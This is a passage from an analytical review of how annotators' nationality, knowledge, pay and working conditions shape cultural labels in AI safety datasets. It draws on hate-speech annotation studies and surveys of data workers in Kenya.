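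Social variety among the annotators probably doesn't explain the low Korean score, which Parrish and colleagues cite as a reason to sample communities within each country. Eight of the nine partners were graduate students, all nine lived in Seoul or Daejeon, and their median age was 27. The vendor's annotators were older and more spread out, judging by a voluntary survey, yet they agreed with each other more.

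Separating the two explanations would require both pools to judge both sets of prompts. If the partners also disagreed about the English prompts, the likelier cause would be the annotators themselves. If the vendor's annotators also disagreed about the Korean prompts, the cause would be the language or the quality of the responses.

### Differences between countries

Three larger studies compared annotators from different countries. All three recruited through platforms or panels rather than through communities, so they show how much nationality matters among platform-sourced annotators.

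In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) present CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts labelled for hate speech. The 1,061 annotators came from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Each had to be a citizen and resident of their country and to have spent most of their life there. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority label became that country's label.

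All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four agreed on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the rest, about 18%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

Annotators came from Prolific for Australia, Britain and South Africa, from Mechanical Turk for the United States, and from Tictag for Singapore. Some of the gap between Singapore and the other countries may therefore come from the type of person who uses Tictag. But the platform can't explain everything, because Americans on Mechanical Turk agreed with Australians and Britons more than South Africans did, even though all three of the other groups used Prolific.

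One post that divided the countries complains that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British majorities called it hateful, and the Singaporean majority didn't. The Singaporeans knew the context far better, but only about one Singaporean in seven is Malay, so a random group of five would include fewer than one Malay on average. A national label can therefore come from local annotators and still leave out the people the post insults.

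For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin and recruited 445 people on Prolific from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. At least five people from each country judged each meme in their own language. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% on average, ranging from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany.

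Some of the Indian and Chinese participants may have been living abroad, because the researchers dropped the residence requirement for those countries when they ran out of recruits. If living abroad brings people's views closer to those of their host country, the study understates the differences.

Two groups of five people will disagree about some memes even if they come from the same country. To measure how much nationality adds, Bui and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each meme, ignoring country. The majority labels of these mixed groups matched about 79% of the time, only five percentage points more than the average pair of countries. A good part of the apparent disagreement between countries is therefore ordinary disagreement between individuals. The true effect of nationality is probably somewhat larger than this comparison suggests, since the mixed groups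 also contain national differences. Two groups drawn from one country would have been a better baseline.

#### Knowledge and values again

Bui and colleagues also asked why Americans and Indians disagreed. Seven people with ties to both countries looked at the memes on which the two groups disagreed and explained each disagreement in their own words. Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms accounted for 54% of the explanations. Another 31% concerned history, politics, or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5%, and the rest were ambiguous.

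The 31% looks mostly like missing knowledge, which a developer could partly supply by explaining the reference to annotators. An explanation wouldn't remove the disagreement in the 54%, which looks more like a difference in values. These shares are rough because the seven people knew that the countries had disagreed, which would encourage them to look for cultural reasons even where the cause was fatigue among five annotators.

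In CREHate, Lee and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different readings of sarcasm and to personal bias on divisive topics. Local knowledge might help annotators interpret sarcasm, but it is unlikely to settle disputes about divisive topics.

#### A wider comparison with a smaller difference

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of the three studies, found the weakest pattern. It recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries from an online survey pool and grouped the countries into eight regions. At least three people from each region rated each of 4,554 English comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale.

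Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from one region and everyone else. Knowing that two people came from the same region therefore helped little in predicting whether they would agree, and in the region around China it didn't help at all.

The scores are low partly because of the study's design. Davani and colleagues picked half of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, and another 40% because they mentioned a group defined by gender, sexuality or religion. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and the other half used their own, which would also create disagreement within a region. The comments were in English and participants had to read it well, which excluded people who know their region mainly through another language. A test built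 around local customs might show much larger regional differences.

The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. When the researchers grouped them by their answers instead of by region, one group had an agreement score of 0.18, higher than any region. Other groups scored as low as 0.07, so shared values don't guarantee agreement either.

Participants in the study could also choose "I do not understand this message", a common safeguard. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. It seems unlikely that Americans understood English comments less well than people in those regions. People may differ in how readily they admit confusion, especially to someone who is paying them, so a developer can't assume that annotators who miss a local reference will report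 it.

### Disagreement inside one country

In *Multi3Hate*, alpha within each country ranged from 0.39 to 0.47. Because labels were split roughly evenly between hateful and not hateful, this implies that two people from the same country disagreed on more than a quarter of the memes. An "Indian label" for one of these memes can therefore depend heavily on which Indians the project recruited.

People who share a community and its rules still disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of records from volunteer moderators of 24 Reddit communities and found that the moderators disputed one case in seven. Many of these cases involved posts whose intent was hard to read, such as trolling. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, linked judgements of hate speech to age and personality among 170 annotators,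 most of them from Prolific. Recruiting annotators locally doesn't remove the influence of age or personality.

The best recent figures for locally recruited annotators come from *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 9,600 comments from YouTube channels popular in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and recruited three annotators in each country through professional networks. The annotators first decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if it did, marked it as negative, positive or neutral, or said they were unsure.

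| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the final label | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Comments about gender | 1,470 | 1,350 | 1,623 |
| Of these, no two annotators agreed on the attitude | 14 | 42 | 306 |

Annotators in Nigeria reached no majority on 19% of the comments about gender, compared with 1% in India. Koch and colleagues cite examples such as "man must hustle" and *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman". One annotator may read such a phrase as description, another as praise, and a third as pressure to conform.

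With three annotators there are only three pairs to compare, and each person belongs to two of them, so one Nigerian with an unusual idea of "neutral" could lower Nigeria's agreement score a lot. The lower score therefore doesn't establish that Nigerians are more divided about gender than Indians are.

Gaps in annotators' language knowledge may also contribute. The Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but not Igbo, which appeared in about 7% of the Nigerian comments. They could use translation tools, but translating *nwanyi oma* as "good woman" leaves out how people use the phrase. Disagreement about the phrase could therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as a real division in Nigerian opinion. The Indian annotators mainly knew English, Hindi and Bengali, while about 11% of the Indian comments contained Tamil. They still agreed well, perhaps because they relied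 on similar translations.

The Indian annotators were also more alike than the Nigerian ones. All three were students in their twenties, while the Nigerians were in their thirties and forties and had backgrounds in computing, business and medicine. That could explain the gap too, but three people per country are too few to test it. Koch and colleagues say that the panels can't represent their countries and that other well-informed panels might reasonably label the comments differently.

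Indian participants had an alpha of 0.40 in *Multi3Hate*, which recruited through a platform, and 0.77 in *GENDIS*, which recruited through local networks. The tasks also differed, so this gap isn't evidence that local recruitment produces better agreement. *Multi3Hate* participants judged whether memes were hateful, while *GENDIS* participants judged comments under detailed rules. One rule counts patronising praise of women as negative, whatever the annotator thinks of it. Rules like this raise agreement by replacing some of the annotators' judgement with the researchers'.

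### Seven outsiders and three locals

Suppose ten annotators judge the chatbot answer that recommends a clock as a gift. Seven are outsiders who have never heard of the taboo, and they accept the answer. The other three, from Taiwan, reject it. The developer can combine the ten labels in several ways.

| Method | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accepted, 7 to 3 | The taboo disappears from the data |
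| Separate label for each group | Accepted by outsiders, rejected by locals | Enough annotators in every group, and records of who belongs to which |
| Weighting by relevant knowledge | Rejected, if each local vote counts for more than 2.33 outsider votes | A fair test of knowledge for every topic |
| Full distribution | 70% accept, 30% reject | Many labels per item, and a later decision about what to do with them |

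#### Majority vote

A majority vote corrects occasional, independent mistakes, but not a gap in knowledge that most of the pool shares. If 30% of a large pool knows the taboo, a random panel of three has a 22% chance of rejecting the answer, a panel of five has a 16% chance, and a panel of eleven has an 8% chance. Buying more labels for each answer, the usual remedy for unreliable data, therefore makes the wrong verdict more likely.

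Adding a few more locals may not help much either. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) estimated how large a minority must be before a vote protects it. They simulated groups of moderators with different mixes of people, using judgements by 16,221 Americans on Mechanical Turk about whether to remove social media comments. For each group of users, they measured how much of the content that group found toxic would be removed.

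When one randomly chosen moderator decided each case, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were as well protected as others once about 40% of moderators were lesbian, gay or bisexual. When a majority of five moderators decided, that share had to be about 70%. Under the same majority rule, about 60% of moderators had to be Black for Black users to be as well protected as white users. A moderator pool that mirrors the population would therefore leave both groups less well protected.

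Each person had rated only some of the comments, so Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the simulation's votes, and everyone involved lived in the United States. The exact thresholds wouldn't carry over to Taiwanese manners. But the three locals are 30% of their pool, and they face the same problem whenever outsiders consistently judge differently from them.

#### Separate labels

Keeping a separate label for each group preserves the local annotators' answer even when they are outnumbered, but the cost grows with the number of groups. CREHate needed 25 labels per post to give five countries a panel of five each, and D3CODE needed at least 24 to give eight regions a panel of three.

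Someone also has to choose the groups. Treating Singaporeans as one group obscures how Malays differ from the rest, and even a Malay group contains differences of age and class. Each further division leaves fewer people to vote in each group. The majority within a group can still outvote a smaller group, just as the seven outsiders outvoted the three locals.

Recording people's group membership can also expose them. The Bangladeshi team on Pluralis collected no demographic data, partly because three volunteers would be easy to identify. This protected the volunteers but left no way to check whether their unanimity extends across religions or classes. Finally, if the same answer has two labels, the training stage must provide some way to determine which one applies to the chatbot's user.

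#### Weighting by knowledge

Weighting lets an informed annotator's vote count for more than an uninformed one's. By a standard result in statistics, independent votes should be weighted by the logarithm of each person's odds of being right. Suppose that on questions about gifts, locals are right nine times in ten and outsiders six times in ten. Each local then gets a weight of ln(9) = 2.2, and each outsider ln(1.5) = 0.41. If three locals reject an answer and seven outsiders accept it, the pool rejects it, by a total weight of 6.6 to 2.8. In practice the outsiders should get even less weight, because their errors aren't independent.

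Some evidence supports giving knowledge this weight. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues cite research in which volunteers with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers did. But knowledge is hard to measure fairly. People who know about presents may know nothing about funerals, so each topic needs its own test.

Another approach, usually called Dawid–Skene after the statisticians who proposed it, needs no test. It starts from something like the majority label, estimates how often each annotator departs from it, gives less weight to those who do so often, and repeats. This is a sensible way to find people who click at random, but it would also give the three locals less weight on every question because they disagreed with the outsiders about Taiwanese customs. Munir and colleagues call this mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy, because it treats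 people with a different view as faulty instruments.

#### Keeping the full distribution

A developer can also record that 70% of annotators accepted the answer and 30% rejected it. This is more accurate than a single "accepted" label, but the percentages describe the annotator pool rather than people in Taiwan. They count the seven annotators who didn't know the taboo and the three who did as if both groups were expressing an opinion. The distribution is informative only if the developer also records which annotators knew the taboo.

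Estimating a distribution well takes many labels. With ten annotators, an observed 30% is compatible with a true figure from about 7% to 65%. With three annotators, as in Pluralis and GENDIS, the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

Training on the full distribution of annotators' choices does not by itself change what a model learns to do. If ten people compare the cheerful yes with a warning and seven prefer the yes, a reward model trained on all ten comparisons should score the yes about 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% chance of being preferred. A unanimous pool would produce a much larger gap, but the yes scores higher in both cases, so training a model to maximise the score will favour it.

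Annotators can also discuss their disagreements before the final vote. Munir and colleagues cite research on hate speech in conflict zones in which disagreement reached 71%, and argue that only deliberation among local experts can resolve disagreement that large. But discussion takes every annotator's time, and a confident or senior annotator may win the argument without being right.

### The case for a single label

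*The Consensus Trap* makes the strongest case against reducing disagreement to one answer. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting treats minority views as noise, and that it usually favours a Western, white and male perspective because those annotators are the most numerous. They also argue that agreement scores make the problem worse, because projects can raise them by removing the people who disagree. They recommend keeping the distribution of labels, collecting annotators' reasons, and giving experts from the community a veto over automated labels.

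The criticism fits the clock case exactly, but as a general account of annotation it goes further than the evidence. Projects can also reach high agreement by writing clearer instructions or by asking about norms that people share. The review's search terms included "epistemic justice", so critics of consensus are probably overrepresented. The review doesn't estimate how often majority voting gives a community the wrong label. The closest figure it cites comes from a system that let developers choose the make-up of a simulated jury, where changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity. That is a lot of decisions in a large dataset, though most didn't depend on who was voting.

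A single label makes sense when a question has a correct answer. Whether a traveller may bring an e-cigarette into Singapore depends on the law, and if three annotators in ten get it wrong, a developer shouldn't preserve their view as a valuable perspective. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness, which a vote easily removes.

Developers also need stable labels to measure progress. If a chatbot's failure rate falls from 10% to 7%, they need to know whether the chatbot improved or the panel became more lenient. Munir and colleagues report that AI teams resist diverse annotator pools because they worry that results won't be reproducible, and describe this as an obstacle to overcome. The worry is reasonable, although keeping the panel fixed and recording who is on it would address much of it.

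Dissent isn't always worth protecting. If three annotators label a comment that women should know their place, the dissenter could be the only one who sees nothing wrong with it, or a woman who objects when two men find it harmless. The data shows a two-to-one split in both cases, so a rule that always follows the majority or always protects the minority will get one of them wrong. The developer needs to know the reasons for the labels and whom the comment affects.

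Dropping the disputed items doesn't avoid the choice. Koch and colleagues excluded comments from the attitude part of their test when annotators hadn't agreed on the attitude, which removed 306 Nigerian comments but only 14 Indian ones. A small classifier they trained then scored highest on Nigeria, whose annotators had agreed least. They attribute this mainly to an easier mix of categories there. But the removed Nigerian comments, almost a fifth of those about gender, were ones that people found hard to classify, so removing them may also have made the Nigerian test easier.

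A consensus label is defensible for a question like the clock one if the annotators behind it know the custom. The three locals agree, so the developer can use "inappropriate" as the label for Taiwan and set aside the seven outsiders' votes, which contain no information about the taboo. If the locals were divided because younger people no longer mind, a single label would hide a difference that users need to know about, and a better answer would mention that older relatives may take offence. In both cases the developer has to keep the individual labels, because a dataset with only the majority's "appropriate" would not show that three people objected.

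## Pay and working conditions

How a project pays annotators can affect whether they record a dissenting view, and keeping individual labels can't preserve a view they never recorded. Annotators paid by the item have a reason to answer quickly, and those who lose money when a client rejects an answer have a reason to give the answer the client expects.

### What published projects paid

Published pay rates are not consistently lower on platforms than in local projects. Some of the highest are for Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe hiring the dataset's 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour.

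Other projects recruited people mainly for their languages. *Aya Model* (2024), about a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, reports that evaluators who compared responses and rated harmful ones received the company's standard pay for highly complex tasks. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asia, 32 graduate students checked material in their native languages. Three linguistics undergraduates at the University of Dhaka labelled Bangla memes for *BanglaMemeX* (2026) and earned five taka, or about four US cents, per meme.

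| Source | Year published | Annotators | Pay | US dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Hired through a labelling platform | US$28–90 an hour | 28–90 |
| *Aya Model* | 2024 | Chosen for their languages | 30 Canadian dollars an hour | About 22 |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Native speakers, mostly international students | US$18 an hour | 18 |
| *SEA-Guard* | 2026 | Native-speaking graduate students | US$18 an hour | 18 |
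| Rastogi and colleagues | 2026 | Students and supervisors at four universities | Average of US$120–150 over 12 weeks | Hours unknown |
| *BanglaMemeX* | 2026 | Undergraduates in Dhaka | 5 taka per meme | Hours unknown |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | Americans on Mechanical Turk | US$7.50–9.50 per five conversations | 15–19 at two sets an hour |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | Americans on Upwork, a freelance marketplace | US$20 an hour | 20 |

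The Mechanical Turk figure assumes that a worker finished two sets of conversations an hour. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least that many, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. But workers who took 45 minutes per set earned only $10 to $12.67 an hour, and they may well have been more careful than the faster workers.

Payment in PLACES, the university red-teaming project, works out at $10 to $12.50 a week. The students in Punjab each submitted about five prompt-image pairs a week. If writing and annotating the pairs took an hour, the pay was respectable, but if it took five hours, the students earned $2 to $2.50 an hour. Time spent in workshops would lower the rate further.

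The Dhaka rate is equally hard to judge because hourly pay depends on how fast a student works. A student who dealt with one meme a minute would earn 300 taka an hour (about $2.45), and one who took three minutes per meme would earn 100 taka.

Community Alignment's rates depended on country and education, so two people could be paid differently for the same comparison. The higher rates probably went to people with more schooling, which is the wrong qualification for cultural questions. If so, a retired market trader who knows the rules about presents would earn less than a graduate who has to guess them. It is also hard to judge anyone's income from the rates, because the median annotator completed only 26 conversations.

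#### Against local wages

An average Kenyan earns about $540 a month, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly $3.10 an hour for a 40-hour week, so even the lowest hourly rate in the table would be very good pay in Nairobi. African crowdsourcing platforms can also pay well. *AfriSwitch* (2026) describes using them to recruit bilingual speakers, at $10 to $50 an hour, to transcribe recordings in 16 African languages and varieties, though transcription needs less cultural judgement than ranking answers.

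Piece rates are harder to compare with wages. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a project to collect speech in Kenyan languages, set its rates above the country's minimum wage. Contributors received 10 shillings (8 US cents) for each text prompt, which they had to supply in both a local language and English. To match the average Kenyan wage, a contributor would have to write and translate a prompt about every minute and a half. People who recorded their voices earned 2,000 shillings ($16) per validated hour, so a speaker who needed three hours to produce one hour of acceptable recordings earned a third of that per hour of work.

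### Conditions in Kenya's data industry

Many data workers in Kenya earn far less than the rates in the table. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 of them in December 2025. Most labelled data, and 33 checked user preferences. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker with that pay and those hours earned between $0.77 and $1.73 an hour. At Community Alignment's lowest rate, an annotator would earn $250, the midpoint of that monthly range, in about nine hours.

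*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports a survey of 81 current and former workers, nearly all of them content moderators, who review material posted online. Of the 58 who answered a question about salary, 34 earned $251 to $500 a month and nine earned more. Employment was often insecure, with 15 of 63 respondents on contracts of less than three months and seven without a contract. Contracts required 27 of 61 respondents to work more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours. The figures don't show whether employers paid for the extra time.

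Both surveys probably overrepresent people with grievances. Wilson and colleagues reached workers through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. The African Content Moderators Union helped design the other survey and distributed it. Most of its respondents (83%) were unemployed when they answered. The results can't establish average conditions in the industry, but both surveys found typical pay below the national average.

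Respondents' answers about who employed them may also be inaccurate. In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, 79 people said they had worked directly for a major technology company, most often OpenAI. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* found that some workers who named Meta also named an outsourcing company, which suggests that they did Meta's work while employed by a contractor. Some of the 79 may also have worked for contractors.

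These conditions can affect labels as well as annotators' livelihoods. Of 63 respondents who described problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. If a vendor's contract forbids discussing the task, even an annotator with strong community ties can't ask a relative about a custom she is unsure of.

#### Organising and the companies' side

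Data workers at Sama, an American outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, were central to founding the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 (Mathenge, *Data Workers Organizing*). A newer group, the Data Labelers Association, campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health services, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. It held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026 (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*).

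Koebler writes that data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. That fits the surveys' lowest-paid respondents better than the typical ones, since $250 a month is about $11 per working day. Freelancers with irregular work may well earn less than vendors' employees, who make up much of the second survey.

Sama has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and the psychological effects of graphic material. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they describe as exploitative conditions. Kipruto, in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, reports that Kenyan gig workers have asked the government to amend three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, which they say favour foreign investors over local workers.

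The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project spanning nine countries, helps data workers research questions they choose themselves and report on their workplaces through essays, podcasts and comics. These accounts can show how confidentiality agreements and quotas work in practice, but not how common they are.

Vendors describe their own practices more favourably. The two companies that supplied annotators for Pluralis, the Asian safety test set, both have formal programmes for workers who handle disturbing material. According to Parrish and colleagues, Welo Data asks workers to opt in to sensitive content, manages their hours and lets them withdraw without consequence. DesiCrew limits screen time, rotates tasks and offers counsellors and a protected way to report grievances. These are descriptions of policy rather than workers' reports, and they concern different companies from the ones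 most Kenyan respondents named, so a direct comparison would be unfair to both sides. A developer could survey a vendor's annotators anonymously to find out whether they have been able to use this support.

### Unpaid time and rejected work

Advertised rates don't cover the time workers spend unpaid. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but most workers earned less because the clients who paid least posted far more of the work.

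The result also depends on how researchers count time spent searching for tasks, doing work that the client rejects, and working on tasks that the worker never submits. Suppose a task pays $12 for an hour's labelling, but the worker spends half an hour finding it. She then earns $8 an hour. If the client rejects a quarter of her labels and pays nothing for them, she earns $6 an hour. A developer who times only the labelling would still report $12.

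Mechanical Turk let clients pay as little as one cent per task, however long the task took, according to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023). This figure describes pay for older datasets, not what platforms pay today.

Workers whose submissions are rejected can lose future tasks as well as the fee. In *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020), a study that used Mechanical Turk, one participant said that the site was their only income and that a rejection would reduce their chances of getting better-paid surveys. The researchers had rejected some people for not completing a validation task, then realised that calling it "practice" had probably caused the confusion. Participants who contacted them could complete the task and have the rejection reversed. The rejection presumably stayed on the records of those who didn't.

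Workers lose their income altogether when their accounts are suspended. This can happen to people who have done nothing wrong, as the faulty lockout on Mechanical Turk in 2024 showed. Workers who know that an automatic system can suspend them have another reason to avoid answers that look unusual.

### How payment can change a label

An annotator who earns 20 cents for each comparison of two answers about gifts would make $12 an hour if she spent a minute on each. If she read both answers closely and checked a doubtful custom with an aunt, she might take four minutes and make $3 an hour. The quick method works well when one answer is obviously bad, but it is most likely to fail on the unfamiliar or ambiguous customs for which the developer wanted local annotators.

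Now suppose the client also rejects labels that look wrong. For the question about the clock, the annotator expects a 70% chance of rejection if she answers "inappropriate" and a 10% chance if she answers "appropriate". She would then earn an average of 6 cents for "inappropriate", the honest label, and 18 cents for "appropriate", which she knows is wrong. Rejections also lower her approval rating, which makes the honest label even less rewarding by comparison. If she has 1,000 submissions, 21 rejections would take her rating below 98%, the level that all of Xu and Malkin's participants exceeded.

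Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, even on easy tasks, so a developer gets fewer labels for the same money. Managers can bring the pressure back through quotas. One team leader interviewed for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* had to enforce a target of 50 tasks a day. Over a nine-hour day with an hour of breaks, that allows less than ten minutes per task, whether it is easy or hard.

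#### What the evidence supports

The closest thing to a comparison is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes about 30 regular workers on Anthropic's early preference data, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task and usually produced 80–85% of each week's preference comparisons. Anthropic's researchers attribute this partly to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations and partly to those workers choosing to do more.

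Two groups of similar size differed in output by a factor of at least four, which is strong evidence that piece rates can affect whose preferences dominate a dataset. The comparison isn't evidence that the faster group's labels were worse, because it doesn't test accuracy and the workers chose their own marketplace and hours. The templates that some of Anthropic's red-teamers used are clearer evidence that piece rates can affect content.

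Raising pay may not improve the quality of answers. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports that earlier research is divided on whether paying more than the minimum wage does so. Higher pay can persuade annotators to read carefully or stay on a project, but it can't give them cultural knowledge they lack, such as what is taboo. They still deserve a fair wage, whether or not their labels improve.

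None of these studies gave the same cultural questions to similar annotators and varied only how they earned their money. To test the effect of rejection, a developer could guarantee payment to half of a group and threaten to reject unusual answers from the other half. If the group with guaranteed pay reported the clock taboo more often, the threat would be suppressing local knowledge. The developer should pay everyone in full afterwards.

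Local projects can apply similar pressure without withholding money. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, had three native speakers label each language. Where their agreement was low, the organisers told them so and asked them to review their labels carefully. The organisers didn't identify the disputed items, so annotators couldn't copy the majority. But the message still suggests that disagreement is a fault, and annotators who hope for more work from the same coordinator may try to avoid it.

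### What local projects leave unpaid

The volunteers who judged chatbot answers for Pluralis had no fee to lose by disagreeing, which may have made their labels more honest. But volunteering takes spare time, which many people who work long hours or care for relatives don't have. The nine Korean partners who labelled answers got some reward in authorship of the paper, though authorship would mean much less to a market trader than to a graduate student.

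Large companies sometimes expect communities to work for nothing. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. A Quechua linguist recalled that when she or her colleagues contacted Google about building language resources, the company proposed that they volunteer. Founders of small firms also said that big technology companies wanted their tools and datasets only if they were free. The Google story is one person's account of one exchange, but the founders' complaint suggests the problem is wider.

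#### Payment through an institution

Projects often pay a local organisation, which then pays the annotators. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts about gender-based violence, drew its annotators from partner civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. The researchers gave these organisations financial support, including compensation for the labelling. Paying through a local organisation can strengthen a group that will keep serving the community after the project ends, and the organisation may know better than a foreign funder how to pay people safely.

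Paying annotators through an organisation also makes individual pay harder to check. The same total could give each annotator a good wage or mostly cover the organisation's rent. Two of the PLACES universities paid by the prompt, so the average of $120 to $150 probably hides large differences between students. Those two also offered extras such as certificates or internet data. *AfriGuard* gives no amount, stating only that contributors were paid "in accordance with international wage standards". Funders could require partners to report what each annotator received and for how many hours, without publishing names.

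Recruiters' pay can also affect who takes part. For languages such as Maasai and Somali, *AfriVoices-KE* paid coordinators 700 shillings for each person who joined and completed an hour of validated speech. This gives coordinators good reason to pick confident readers who live nearby, since an elderly herder who needs several visits brings in the same amount.

#### When the money runs out

Local recruitment has costs beyond speakers' pay that platform clients rarely face. If a field worker for *AfriVoices-KE* made an overnight trip to record 20 people, the venue, accommodation, refreshments and phone credit would cost between 11,000 and 15,000 shillings at the project's rates, before meals and transport. This would add 550 to 750 shillings per speaker to the 2,000 that each earns for an hour of speech.

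A grant can pay for this work once, but safety testing needs people to judge new answers repeatedly, because chatbots change every few months and customs and slang change too. If the funding ends after 12 weeks, the students find other work and the developer has to recruit and train again. Platforms have an advantage because many clients share the cost of keeping workers available, although platforms can also close, as Mechanical Turk did.

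Karya, an Indian non-profit that offers language work to people on low incomes through a phone app, combines features of both sources. By 2023 it had set a minimum of about $5 an hour and promised workers royalties when it resold data they had made. Royalties depend on finding another buyer, so they can't replace a decent wage for the original work. Better pay alone also doesn't show that Karya's labels are more accurate. Testing that would require comparing them with labels from similar people who worked on ordinary terms.

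### Distress from harmful material

Local annotators may find harmful material especially hard to look at because it concerns people like them. PLACES warned its students that they might see distressing images, let them leave at any time, and gave them practical advice and a list of mental health resources. In Punjab, the budget also covered a counsellor, and about 39% of the students used the service.

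That is a high proportion for a part-time student project. Rastogi and colleagues take it as a sign of how important such support is. It doesn't measure how many students the images harmed, because some may have gone to talk about exams or family problems, and others may have been distressed but stayed away. Still, a list of resources would not have shown that so many students would see a counsellor if one was available. Budgeting for a counsellor at every site would be sensible.

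Anthropic's red-teamers, who could choose topics within their own tolerance, reported a better experience. Ganguli and colleagues found through surveys and informal feedback that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The difference may be partly because these workers were writing to a chatbot rather than looking at pictures. Workers may also hesitate to complain to the company that pays them, and those who disliked the task could have left before anyone asked for their feedback.

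Exposure to graphic content is more sustained in commercial data work. Of the 134 Kenyans Wilson and colleagues surveyed, 89 saw such content at work, 60 of them daily. Workers with more exposure didn't consistently earn more, even after the researchers accounted for hours and experience. In the union's survey, 54 of 63 respondents reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that months of annotating pornography and posing as a sexual chatbot left him with insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and damaged his marriage.

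Most published projects rely on letting annotators opt out of upsetting work. Cohere's evaluators could decline harmful material at any time and had access to two mental health services, while the *SEA-Guard* students could stop if they felt uncomfortable. Opting out works best when people keep their pay, because an annotator paid per item who skips 50 upsetting items loses the fee for all 50, even if the project promises that leaving has no consequences.

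Protecting annotators can also change whose judgements reach the dataset. DesiCrew assesses candidates' resilience at interview before giving them disturbing work. This probably prevents some suffering, but it may also turn away people who have been hurt by a slur or threat and would recognise a new version of it fastest. A project could keep them involved by giving them short sessions on a few disputed items, with full pay and a counsellor available, and leaving most of the material to others.

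## Who defines harm and who controls the data

Annotators who are well paid and have access to a counsellor may still have no say over what their labels mean. Someone else usually chooses the topic, writes the guidelines, settles disputes, decides which answers to reject and owns the finished data. If the client does all of this, a local annotator's labels can record the client's judgement instead of the annotator's own.

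### One label in Venezuela

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with workers on three platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. One platform worker, referred to as Gonzalo, had labelled social media posts as hateful or not. He gave the sentence "kick the latinos out" as an example of why this was difficult, explaining that the client wouldn't regard it as hateful but a Latino would read it differently.

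Suppose this sentence is in Gonzalo's next batch. The client has chosen the topic and written a guideline, but its easy examples don't settle the case. Gonzalo can't ask, because workers on these platforms had no way to send feedback to clients. If he answers "hateful", the client may mark him wrong, and some of the instructions in the study threatened workers with a ban and no pay for poor answers. He therefore has good reason to answer "not hateful". The client then owns a label from a native Spanish speaker in Latin America that reflects the client's own opinion of a sentence about Latinos. Anyone who reuses the dataset will probably take the label for a Latin American opinion.

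A better written definition might not have helped. One hate speech guideline in the study covers any "negativity" towards a group based on a protected attribute, which seems to include this sentence. The client decided borderline cases, and workers found that out when their answers came back marked as errors.

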